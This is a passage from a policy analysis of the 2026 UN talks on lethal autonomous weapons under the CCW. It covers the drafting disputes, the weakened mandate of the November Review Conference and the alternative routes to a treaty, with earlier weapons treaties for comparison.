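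The December text includes "identify", followed by a sentence saying that human-set parameters do not exclude a weapon. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair explained in January 2026 that he had added the sentence to address fears of a narrower scope. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because the chair was responsible for the draft and gave his reason for the change. The opponents of "identify" lost the argument over the word but gained a safeguard. The safeguard cannot be credited to the ICRC and Article 36 alone, since three governments had made the same argument.

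The consultation of 28 January 2026 was for observers only, including states outside the CCW. The table shows what happened to four of their requests.

| Request in January | What happened later in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restore the language on predictability, reliability and traceability | The terms were back in the draft by August, but delegations removed them before adoption |
| Ban autonomous weapons that target people | The August draft had no such ban |
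| Remove "lethal" from the term for the weapons | The final characterisation refers explicitly to loss of life |
| Remove the exception for keeping unlawful LAWS for training and countermeasures | The chair deleted the whole paragraph, including its restriction on manufacture and transfer |

The first request seems to have succeeded temporarily, but an earlier version of the text had contained the same terms, and governments discussed the draft for a week in March. So the chair might have restored the terms without hearing from any observer.

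Simply comparing requests with drafts would be misleading for the last change. One participant had asked for the paragraph to be deleted, so the deletion would count as a success. But others had objected only to the exception, and the deletion removed the restriction as well.

### Compromises in the evening

During the March 2026 session, delegations held informal talks in the evenings. According to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, the chair said that the previous evening's discussion and that day's session had produced "converging ideas" on human involvement. France praised the "spirit of compromise" of the night before, and Austria said there had been "some breakthrough" on a key issue that morning.

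In a private meeting, a delegate can ask whether a rival would accept one phrase in return for another. If the rival refuses, neither government has publicly abandoned its position. In a formal session, the offer would go into a transcript that ministers at home could read.

The praise is first-hand evidence that the evening meetings helped, though diplomats tend to give generous praise on the last day. A better test is whether the compromises lasted. Governments were still arguing about the characterisation and human control in the final hours in September, so the March progress was at best partial.

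Private talks also favour delegations with enough staff. Austria noted that such talks were difficult for some countries and asked for a summary of the results in the formal session. Australia wanted to know the subjects in advance so that delegations could consult their capitals and arrive with possible compromises.

### Research on climate and plastics talks

Accounts of how ideas about autonomous weapons spread are largely histories of campaigns and terms. *Architecture Without an Architect?* goes back to the founding of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 and calls the progress since then "halting, at best", partly because of disputes over what "LAWS" and "meaningful human control" mean. Such histories can show who used an idea first, but not what governments would have agreed to without the campaigns.

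*Functions of COP side-events in climate-change governance* (Hjerpe and Linnér, 2010) draws on two surveys of more than 2,000 side-event participants and organisers at the UN climate conferences COP-13 and COP-14. All groups of participants found the events useful for their work, particularly those from Africa and the least developed countries. Hjerpe and Linnér also reported that new subjects had historically appeared at side events before entering the formal talks.

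Schroeder and Lovell (2012), in *The role of non-nation-state actors and side events*, found that 60 to 75 per cent of side events at recent climate conferences related directly to items under negotiation. But they concluded that the format did not do enough to connect outside groups' work with the formal process. The percentage also does not show that the events influenced negotiations, because organisers can choose subjects already on the agenda.

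The largest of these studies covers 4,688 climate side events from 2003 to 2023. In *Tracing inclusivity at UNFCCC conferences through side events and interest group dynamics*, Xie, Escher and colleagues (2025) used software to sort the events' titles and descriptions into 63 topics, and mapped which organisations worked together. Events on fossil fuels were rare in the early years but grew to nearly half of all energy events after 2011. The formal conference text first addressed fossil fuels in 2021. The environmental groups that hosted events on phasing out fossil fuels also worked together more closely than the hosts of other energy events.

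A ten-year lead is consistent with the claim that side events can prepare a subject for negotiation, but does not prove it, because growing public concern about fossil fuels could have led to both the events and the formal text.

*Functions of side events in environmental negotiations*, a 2025 conference paper, draws on field notes that researchers took at four sessions of the plastics treaty talks between November 2023 and August 2025. Their earlier literature review had identified 26 possible functions of side events. At the talks, they found that side events may influence both the negotiations and what participants do elsewhere, and that the results can differ from what organisers expect.

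The GGE and the climate talks both work by consensus, so their side events face a similar obstacle. GGE side events may be just as useful to small delegations that have no specialist on autonomous weapons. Access is also uneven in both forums. Developing countries make up 78 per cent of the parties to the climate convention but hosted only 25 per cent of the energy events at the 2023 conference. No developing country's government hosted a GGE side event in 2026.

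The GGE differs greatly from the climate conferences in size and subject, however. The 4,688 events average about 234 per climate conference, while the GGE had ten side meetings in all of 2026. Climate negotiators deal with many agenda items at once, so they can take up a new topic more easily than a group with a single mandate can. Governments can also discuss forests or solar power without revealing how they fight. Because the GGE has so few events and delegations, a researcher would learn more from interviewing diplomats before and after each meeting than from sorting event titles by computer.

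### How much can persuasion achieve under consensus?

Agreement at a side event is weak evidence of persuasion, because diplomats who attend an event on banning autonomous weapons may already favour a ban. Surveys also depend on who chooses to take part. For the *COP 26 Side Events and Exhibits Survey* (2022), the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) contacted 795 organisers and co-organisers, and 116 replied. Organisers whose events had gone badly may have been less willing to reply.

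Many accounts of success also come from people who worked for it. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose 40 delegates held side events every day of the 2014 meeting. She reported that most nations that spoke highlighted meaningful human control, and she named ten. The organisation Article 36 named only five that made strong statements about human control over individual attacks. Both accounts may be accurate, because Article 36 applied a stricter test, but neither organisation had much reason to look for delegates who were unimpressed.

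The consensus rule is a bigger problem. Suppose 120 of the CCW's 128 parties are certain to let a text pass, and each of the other eight has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. If the eight decide independently, the text has about a 17 per cent chance of passing. Making the 120 more enthusiastic would not improve that chance, but raising each of the eight to 90 per cent would increase it to about 43 per cent. Most side events in Geneva probably reach the 120 more easily than the eight.

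A change of government can also undo whatever persuasion side events achieve, as the American reversal in the General Assembly's votes on LAWS suggests.

Defenders of informal work can reply that it influences which proposals governments consider, even if it cannot make them choose one. This influence matters most near a deadline. Acheson reports that in January 2026 the chair urged delegations not to suggest new ideas and to look for solutions within the existing text. By then, an idea that had entered the discussion in 2013 or 2014 had a clear advantage over new ones.

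The debate over human control supports this reply. Russia opposed the GGE's formula in May 2025 but accepted that people can exercise control by limiting a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation, or by deactivating it. The United States acknowledged that controlling a weapon is one way to comply with humanitarian law. Both governments disputed the form and legal status of human control, but neither proposed leaving the subject out of the text. Campaigners helped to keep it at the centre of the talks, though they were not solely responsible, since American and British policy already mentioned human judgement or control before April 2013.

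A proposal can also be discussed for years without entering a draft. Human Rights Watch had explained the risks of weapons that target people at several GGE meetings before it asked again for a ban in January 2026, but governments still did not include one in the draft.

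## What did the November 2026 Review Conference decide?

The seventh Review Conference gave the GGE two more years and a new task, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. It postponed deciding whether that instrument will be binding. Most governments had wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, but they gave up that goal in stages between Thursday 19 November and about 3:30 a.m. on Saturday.

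### Plans for one, two and five years

The GGE's September report recommended that the conference endorse the set of elements. It contained no plan for later work, but governments brought several to the conference.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the shortest timetable. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that they wanted an expert group, open to all parties, to negotiate a protocol in 2027. The expert group would have met for 25 days in three sessions and submitted a draft to that year's annual meeting. The proposal did not name any weapons to ban and left negotiators to build on the set of elements. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

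On 23 October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference committee on future LAWS work, released his own draft mandate. It also called for a draft protocol, but by 2028, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The total of 30 days was only five more than the seven states had asked for. Schialer and the conference's president-designate, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, began closed consultations on the draft on 28 October.

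The United States preferred five years of work on a non-binding instrument. Four days before the conference opened, Human Rights Watch (2026) announced that it, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that early in the week a clear majority backed Schialer's timetable of a protocol by 2028, while about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The 2028 date in the final decision was therefore a smaller concession for most treaty supporters than it may appear. The United States had to move further on the timetable, from five years to two.

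### The dispute over observers

The conference began with an argument about who could speak, which Russia had signalled at the preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, Russia's delegate said the chapter on observers in the rules of procedure does not automatically entitle them to speak in plenary sessions. He complained of politicised accusations against states in 2022 and 2023. Russia agreed to confirm the rules for the September meeting only, and said its agreement would be void if observers made accusations again.

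On 12 and 13 November, two annual meetings on existing CCW protocols, one on mines and booby-traps and the other on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting an agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that Russia had set conditions for observers. They would have to speak in a single block at the end of the day and avoid politics, and the whole block would stop if any state complained of a breach.

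Russia was mainly concerned with the European Union, which has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war against Ukraine. Ireland said that the conditions would give states "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members objected that a single delegation would take over powers that belong to the president. The United States also criticised the conditions, so the two leading opponents of a treaty disagreed on procedure.

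Russia reasonably argued that a right to attend need not include a right to speak. But a president can already ask speakers to keep to the subject. Under the Russian conditions, one remark by the EU about Ukraine could also have stopped the ICRC from speaking about the effects of autonomous weapons.

When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia's objection blocked the agenda, and Thöni stopped the public proceedings before noon to hold informal consultations. Six hours later he was still looking for a solution, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The Russian delegate promised him "full, positive and constructive support".

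Russia probably cared about the issue of observers for its own sake. It and other parties had argued about observers since 2023, and it had just held up two meetings that were not about LAWS. But the delay also suited any government that did not want a mandate, and campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

A vote could not easily have ended the dispute. The rules of procedure allow votes on some points, but Russia was objecting to how the conference would apply those rules. Løvold quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has turned from an aspiration into "a requirement without which action is impossible".

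For much of the week, governments therefore met informally in private, with only a handful of public sessions. Observers could not follow the decisive talks, which the UN did not broadcast. The conference also did not review how states are carrying out the Convention. Nakamitsu told reporters she was disappointed that procedural disagreements had prevented this review at a time of more conflicts and more civilian casualties, according to A News.

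### From "negotiate a protocol" to "elaborate an instrument"

In a public session on Tuesday, Pakistan said the decision on autonomous weapons "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Support for a treaty was broad by the midpoint of the conference. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at that point. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they would make up about 77 per cent of its members.

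On Thursday Russia repeatedly asked for changes to the draft final report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding measures. Both details come from Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a compilation of agency reports. Despite its headline, the talks were still under way when it was published.

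The talks ran past their Friday deadline. Delegates moved to a smaller room upstairs because technicians needed the assembly hall to prepare the opening ceremony of the world chess championship match. During a break shortly before midnight, many gathered around Russia's representative, and a group of 15 later continued talking on a staircase, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which is based on AFP's reporting.

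Løvold's account gives the wording at each stage.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
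| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Thursday's alternative wording, "consider and formulate", came directly from the 2023 mandate. If it had been adopted, the GGE would have continued with much the same task.

Løvold is a campaigner describing a closed meeting, and parts of his account rest on what delegates told each other in the corridors. But AFP independently saw the draft on a framework protocol. Yeni Şafak reported that Thöni also confirmed the last change, telling reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The steps between that draft and the last change are less certain.

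The conference finished at about 4:45am. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* gives the time as nearly 4:45, and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats the *Guardian*'s "just before 5am".

### Who objected?

Accounts differ on who was responsible. A diplomat told AFP during the night that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. The context indicates that this was Russia, whose head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States, and ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) adds Israel. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told journalists that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were hiding behind Russia.

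These accounts are compatible. The United States could have accepted negotiations as long as they did not have to end in a binding text, while Russia opposed the word "negotiations" itself. Once Russia had refused, the United States had little need to object openly. Because the decisive talks were private, there is no public record of what the United States would have accepted if Russia had dropped its objection.

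### What the new wording allows

The 2023 mandate required the GGE to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" and "other possible measures" (reprinted in UNODA, 2025). The table compares the 2023 mandate with the seven states' proposal and the November 2026 mandate.

| | 2023 mandate | Seven-state proposal | 2026 mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "Further consider and formulate" | Negotiate | "Elaborate" |
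| Product | "A set of elements of an instrument", and other possible measures | A draft protocol | "An instrument" |
| Legal form | Open: "without prejudging its nature" | Binding on states that accept it | Open; the group will recommend a form |
| Deadline | End of 2026, preferably 2025 | Annual meeting of 2027 | 2028 |

The difference between "negotiate" and "elaborate" is mostly political. A government that agrees to negotiate signals that it is ready to bargain over commitments, which Russia did not want to do. "Elaborate" means to work something out in detail, which does not rule out a treaty. The UN's 2024 cybercrime convention, for example, came from a committee that the General Assembly created, on a Russian proposal, to "elaborate" a convention.

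That committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. In Geneva, the change from "protocol" to "instrument" was therefore a bigger loss for supporters of a treaty than the change of verb. An instrument can be a protocol, but it can also be a political declaration or a code of conduct. According to Løvold, "protocol" was already gone from the draft by 2:00, while "negotiate" was still in it.

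Suppose that in 2027 Austria proposes an article banning autonomous weapons that target people. Under the seven-state text, Russia could have opposed the ban itself but could hardly have objected to drafting treaty articles. Under the 2023 mandate, the group could have recorded the ban as one "element" without deciding what kind of document it belonged in. Under the new mandate, Austria can propose the article because an instrument needs a text. Russia can reply that the article should be a voluntary guideline, and nothing in the mandate contradicts that.

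The reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" would have helped Austria in that argument. Without it, the group may still draft prohibitions, but no government has agreed in advance that the instrument should contain any. Thöni told reporters that the work should clarify which weapons can be forbidden under humanitarian law and which can be regulated. This resembles the two-tier approach, but it is his own description of the process, and a delegation that disagrees can cite the shorter text.

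The mandates of 2021 and 2023 also contained the words "by consensus", and the parties would probably have applied the same practice to the seven-state proposal. In practice, Russia and the United States already had a veto over any future move towards binding rules in the CCW, although Løvold writes that they have now obtained one. They avoided having to use it against a finished draft protocol, which would have been politically more awkward.

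The provision on legal form is the clearest departure from 2023. According to Nakamitsu, the experts will advise the parties on what legal form to choose, and a binding protocol is one option. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" had let the group set that question aside for three years, but now the group has to discuss it. The experts could still recommend a non-binding text or fail to agree on a recommendation, and the parties would have to decide by consensus in either case.

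Several press reports obscure these differences. ABC Color wrote that 128 countries had agreed to open formal negotiations, although the conference had dropped the word "negotiations". Bot Mutiny reported in its headline that the talks had collapsed, but they ended with an agreed mandate.

### The conference of 2021 and the meeting of 2025

The sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, also declined to open negotiations. The Japan Times reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked progress towards binding rules, and that the result did not reflect eight years of work. The conference asked the GGE only for "possible measures", a mandate that a list of good practices could have satisfied.

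Since then the object of the group's work has changed from "possible measures" in 2021 to "a set of elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026, each closer to a finished text. But such wording may not lead to an agreement for years. In both the 2021 and 2023 mandates, the parties told the group to take into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols, and by 2026 they had still not agreed to write another one.

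The annual meeting of 12 November 2025 had done very little to prepare for the conference. According to Varella, it lasted 31 minutes, and delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report. They set the dates of the two 2026 GGE sessions and the Review Conference. Without a debate, delegates had no reason to argue about observers, so that problem remained unresolved a year later.

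The meeting did not find a president for the Review Conference either. The Eastern European Group gave up its turn to nominate one, and the Non-Aligned Movement then could not present a candidate. The group of Western European and other states nominated Thöni on 17 June 2026, and the parties confirmed him a week later. He had less than five months to prepare the conference. Varella was not surprised that few delegations wanted the job, since some states had used procedural arguments to block substantive debate at earlier CCW meetings.

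### Reactions to the agreement

Thöni called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, and took it as evidence that diplomacy can still work in a divided world. His main argument was that the major military powers had agreed to work towards an instrument. He had an interest in presenting his own conference as a success, but the argument has some merit, since Russia and the United States have both let the CCW begin writing a text.

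Nakamitsu said people could see the glass as "half full or half empty", according to the AP report carried by WFTV. The result fell short of Guterres's target, but she said the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open". She called two years a very compressed timeframe and urged governments to start work on Monday.

The Red Cross regretted that the parties had missed an opportunity to agree from the start that the result would be legally binding. It argued that AI systems could already act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. It asked states to find a way to act on the vote of 163 governments in the First Committee the month before.

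Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as "watered-down". It said over 95 states had supported a treaty, but a small number had weakened the text in the final hours, leaving the status of the future document uncertain. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that armies were already deploying the technology while governments delayed. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found the result deeply disappointing because it did not provide the urgent action needed to agree new rules, according to Head Topics' *128 Nations Back Two-Year Process for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Treaty in Geneva*.

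Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". This is too harsh on the mandate, which requires the group to produce a text, but the group could still end up only talking.

Delegations in favour of a treaty were more restrained. Meyer had insisted during the night that governments could not leave "with empty hands", and afterwards he told AP that diplomats are very slow. A Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail quoted a diplomat from another country that supports new law, who called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". Neither agency's report quotes a Russian or American delegate on the result, although those governments did most to shape it. Rain Liivoja, a director of the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, thought that nobody had wanted this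 decision but everyone could grudgingly live with it.

### Is the new mandate an advance?

The new mandate goes modestly further than the 2023 one. The group has to draft an instrument, rather than list what one might contain, and recommend its legal form. A delegation that tries to limit the talks to general principles will find it harder to justify this under the mandate.

The decision is a defeat compared with what most governments wanted on Monday. They arrived with a draft that promised negotiations on a protocol by 2028, but the decision kept only the date. Missing that date carries no penalty, because the parties can extend the group's mandate if it runs late.

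The diplomat who said it could have been much worse was probably thinking of what would have happened if the conference had closed on Friday without a decision. The GGE's old mandate expired with its report, so the group would have had no mandate to continue in 2027. Supporters of a treaty had to choose between a weak text and no text, and Russia had less to lose from no text than they did.

The GGE completed its set of elements within its three-year deadline by removing what a few delegations would not accept, much of it in the last two days. If the same thing happens in 2028, the instrument will be ready on time but may add little to existing humanitarian law.

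The first sessions should show whether the change of wording matters. If the next chair opens with a draft in numbered articles and delegations begin amending it, the group will in effect be negotiating. Delegations may instead spend those sessions repeating that Friday night's argument about whether an instrument may contain prohibitions.

Procedural disputes could also obstruct the talks again. Reports of the outcome mention no settlement of the dispute over observers. A meeting of the parties will have to decide on any instrument, and Russia could raise the same objection there before anyone has discussed the text.

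### Meetings in 2027 and 2028

The published accounts of the decision do not give dates for the group's sessions or the number of days it will meet. Early on Saturday the UN said the private talks covered the "mandate and modalities" of the future group, so the timetable was part of the bargaining. Schialer's draft had provided for 15 days a year, or 30 days in total, as many as the group had over the previous three years. At the old rate of ten days a year, it would have 20 days to write the instrument.

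## Could rules be made outside the consensus forum?

Any party to the CCW can still stop the GGE from recommending a protocol in 2028, so treaty supporters have reason to consider other routes. A party could request a special conference under Article 8 of the CCW, the General Assembly could call a conference by majority vote, or a group of willing states could write a treaty on its own. None of these routes can bind a state without its consent.

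| Route | Who can start it | Who can block it | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8 of the CCW | Any party, if a majority of the parties then agrees to a conference | No single state can stop the conference from meeting, but one might be able to stop it from adopting a protocol | States that accept the protocol |
| General Assembly conference | Any UN member, if a majority votes for its resolution | One state, if the resolution requires consensus; otherwise only a large group voting together | States that ratify the treaty |
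| Process run by willing states | Any government prepared to invite others | Nobody outside the process; those inside choose their own voting rules | States that ratify the treaty |

### A proposal under Article 8

In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* recommended Article 8 as an option if the Review Conference could not agree to negotiate. One or more parties would send a written proposal for a protocol to the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, who keeps its official records. The Secretary-General would notify all the parties and ask whether they wanted a conference. If a majority of at least 18 parties agreed, the Secretary-General would have to convene one "promptly".

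The campaign puts the required majority at 65 of the 128 parties. By September 2026, 70 parties had endorsed negotiations on the basis of the GGE's text, so there may be enough votes. But some of those parties may not want to bypass Russia and the United States, and losing six would leave too few. Article 8 also sets no deadline for replies and does not explain how to count governments that never answer. If 40 replied and 25 agreed, someone could argue that 25 was a majority of the replies and above the minimum of 18. A conference with so little support would probably begin with a dispute over whether it should have been convened.

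The CCW requires the UN Secretary-General to invite every state to a conference on a new protocol, including the more than 60 UN members outside the CCW. Those states could take part fully, whereas at a conference on amendments they could only observe. To accept the new protocol, they would have to join the CCW and accept at least one other protocol.

The last step, adopting the protocol, is difficult because the conference must do it "in the same manner as this Convention", which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Russia would probably argue that a single objection is therefore enough to block a protocol. Supporters of the protocol could answer that the word "consensus" does not appear in the article, and could cite the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a conference adopts a treaty by a two-thirds vote unless the states decide otherwise. Nobody has settled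 the point, because the CCW's parties have adopted all their protocols by consensus.

Winning such a vote could also damage the CCW. Under Article 9, a party can leave the Convention with a year's notice, which also takes it out of every protocol. An outvoted Russia could leave to escape the existing restrictions on mines and incendiary weapons, although they would still apply to it until the end of any war it was fighting when the year ran out.

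### A conference called by the General Assembly

If the First Committee and then the full Assembly approved a resolution calling a treaty conference, the resolution would set the dates and voting rules, and the UN would have to find money for the conference. The conference would elect a president, negotiate a text and adopt it. Governments would then sign and ratify the treaty.

The voting rules matter more than the forum. In December 2009 the UN General Assembly called a conference on the international arms trade but required it to work by consensus. Governments met for four weeks in July 2012 and failed to agree after the United States, followed by Russia, asked for more time. At a second conference in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final text. Supporters took the text back to the Assembly, which adopted it as the Arms Trade Treaty on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with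 23 abstentions.

In December 2016, the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons under its own rules of procedure, this time without requiring consensus. Negotiators began in March 2017 and adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July by 122 votes to 1. The nuclear-armed states did not take part, and they could not have blocked the text alone if they had.

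The 163 states that supported the October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons would be more than enough to call a conference. But a government can vote for negotiations and still want them held in the CCW, as South Africa's warning in September shows. The First Committee also will not meet again until October 2027. Unless the Assembly acts between its main sessions, a conference could hardly open before 2028, when the GGE is due to finish.

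The Assembly could also start with another round of talks. Just Security suggests that the June 2026 exchanges might lead to a single forum on military AI and related issues, but expects this to be difficult.

### A treaty among willing states

Human Rights Watch (2022) argued four years before the Review Conference that the CCW had gone as far as it could on autonomous weapons. It wanted a process in which every participant was committed to new law, a majority could make decisions, governments had a clear deadline, and a wide range of states and organisations took part.

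The 2008 ban on cluster munitions shows how such a process works. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, many of which don't explode until somebody touches them. After the CCW's third Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway announced its own process. In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008.

The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) records that governments next met in Lima in May 2007, in Vienna in December, and in Wellington in February 2008, by which time they had a draft dated 21 January. In a declaration there, they welcomed Ireland's decision to host the negotiations, which opened in Dublin on 19 May and ended with an agreed treaty on 30 May.

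Governments had to endorse the Wellington declaration to participate fully in the Dublin conference on cluster munitions. Others could only observe, so states that opposed any ban had no part in deciding its wording. The rules also allowed delegates to adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote, but they did not need one.

Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand helped lead that process and were among the seven states that proposed a one-year negotiation on autonomous weapons in November 2026. If they started their own process, they could begin with the stronger rolling text of December 2025 instead of the GGE's final report, and add the requirements on traceability and reliability that the GGE removed in September.

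### The May 2025 consultations in New York

The Assembly held its own consultations on LAWS on 12 and 13 May 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), officials from 96 countries attended, including at least two dozen countries that had not joined the CCW. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, said that every UN member, regardless of its size or technology, should help write the rules because the risks are global.

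Governments discussed several subjects that receive little attention in Geneva. Algeria said that autonomous weapons "fundamentally challenge the right to life" by removing human judgement from decisions to use lethal force. El Salvador and Ireland had similar concerns. Austria, Costa Rica, Guatemala and others worried that nobody could be held responsible for unlawful attacks.

Policing is the clearest example of the difference between the two forums. If police sent an armed drone to a riot and the drone's software selected people to shoot, the CCW would not normally apply. The convention, as amended in 2001, excludes riots and other internal disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. Human rights law would still apply.

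The parties could lift this limit, because the 2001 amendment allows later protocols to change the scope of their own application. They could write a protocol that covered the police, but this would require consensus, and in September 2026 the GGE instead limited its text to humanitarian law.

The consultations also covered the spread of these weapons to more countries and to armed groups. The GGE deleted a paragraph restricting the manufacture and transfer of unlawful LAWS. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR, in *Killer robots* (2026), that criminal groups, among others, can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. A treaty could require governments to control exports and punish private buyers, though many of the components are ordinary civilian electronics.

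A New York process could cover all of this, but governments would have more to disagree about on a longer agenda. For example, a state willing to limit autonomous missiles might reject rules for its police.

### Five earlier treaties

Governments have used the CCW, the Assembly and independent processes to make rules on other weapons. The times in the table start from the decision or meeting that began each process, so they are only roughly comparable.

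| Treaty | Where governments wrote it | Start and adoption | Time | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on blinding lasers | CCW | First expert meeting, February 1994; October 1995 | About 20 months | Few major military powers |
| Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention | Independent process led by Canada | October 1996; September 1997 | 11 months | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
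| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Independent process led by Norway | February 2007; May 2008 | 15 months | The same six, and Brazil |
| Arms Trade Treaty | UN conferences, then the Assembly | December 2009; April 2013 | 40 months | Russia and India; the United States signed but did not ratify |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | UN conference | December 2016; July 2017 | 6 months | All nine nuclear-armed states |

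The CCW can be quick when the main powers want a result. In *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a history of the treaty, Sandoz (2010) calls blinding lasers a rare and perhaps unique case of governments banning a weapon before anyone had used it in war. ICRC experts had drawn attention to the danger, and the protocol left armies free to use lasers for other purposes, such as measuring distances. The United States, Russia, China and India all eventually accepted the protocol. The CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war also took only two years, the same time the GGE now has.

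Autonomous weapons are much harder to regulate than blinding lasers were. Armies gave up little when blinding lasers were banned, because they had not built their plans around them. Several armies are already using or buying autonomous weapons, and some regard them as essential.

Even when the main powers want to keep a weapon, other governments can agree to ban it outside the CCW, as they did with anti-personnel mines. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on these mines but still allowed most of them. For example, a force could lay mines without a self-destruct mechanism if it fenced and monitored the area. In October Canada invited governments to return within 14 months to sign a complete ban, and 122 signed in December 1997.

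The convention also influenced some countries that never joined. Open exports of anti-personnel mines had nearly stopped by the early 2000s, although the United States had halted its own before the convention existed. In 2014 President Barack Obama limited American use to the Korean peninsula. Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but agreed to send mines to Ukraine two years later. The convention may have made these weapons harder to defend politically, but it could not stop presidents from reversing American policy.

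The evidence on cluster munitions is similar. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, partly because the political climate had made foreign sales difficult. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions from its stocks to Ukraine, where Russia was already using its own on a large scale.

States negotiated the Arms Trade Treaty mostly under a consensus rule, but not every large exporter has joined. China abstained in the 2013 vote on the text and joined in 2020, which suggests that a vote need not keep reluctant states out permanently. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has had the least visible effect on the states it most concerns. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it or given up its weapons because of it.

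### Withdrawals from the landmine convention

Until 2025 no state had left the landmine convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December of that year, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined, and they cited the military threat from Russia. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention during the war, although the text does not provide for suspension and does not let a country leave during a conflict.

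Parties to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines promise never to use them "under any circumstances", including against an enemy that does. Only five of about 165 parties have withdrawn, but they had the strongest reason to want mines, so their decisions are a better test of the treaty than those of countries with no threatening neighbour.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same problem. Suppose Finland gave up drones that select individual soldiers, while Russia deployed 10,000 of them along the border. Finnish officers would soon ask to leave the treaty. They would have less reason to leave if the treaty banned only weapons with unpredictable effects, because commanders don't want those anyway.

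The five states still have to follow the CCW's weaker rules on mines, which they accepted separately. Any anti-personnel mines they lay must be detectable, and they must either disable themselves or lie in a marked area under guard. The United States, Russia and China have accepted those rules too. The strict convention and the weaker protocol therefore support each other, because a government that leaves the convention must still follow the protocol.

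### Breadth or strength?

Defenders of the CCW can cite Sandoz's explanation of the reasoning behind consensus. A government that has agreed to a text should be more willing to ratify it later, and restrictions on weapons work best when nearly every state accepts them. The laser protocol is good evidence for this.

He also gives the main counterargument. Some governments demanded large concessions in return for consensus, received them, and then failed to ratify the weakened text. The other states were left with weaker rules and no extra member. Human Rights Watch (2021) recorded a similar complaint from Ireland, which said after some states blocked talks on incendiary weapons that consensus had handed "the power of veto to a small number of states".

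Whether a strong treaty that some states reject would protect more people than a weaker text that every state accepts depends partly on who would carry out the unlawful attacks. Suppose that states outside the strong treaty would carry out 80 per cent of them, and that the treaty would prevent half of the rest. It would then prevent 10 per cent of all unlawful attacks, and the weaker text would do better if it prevented more than that. A text that only repeated existing law might not, because the states carrying out the attacks would already be breaking the same rules.

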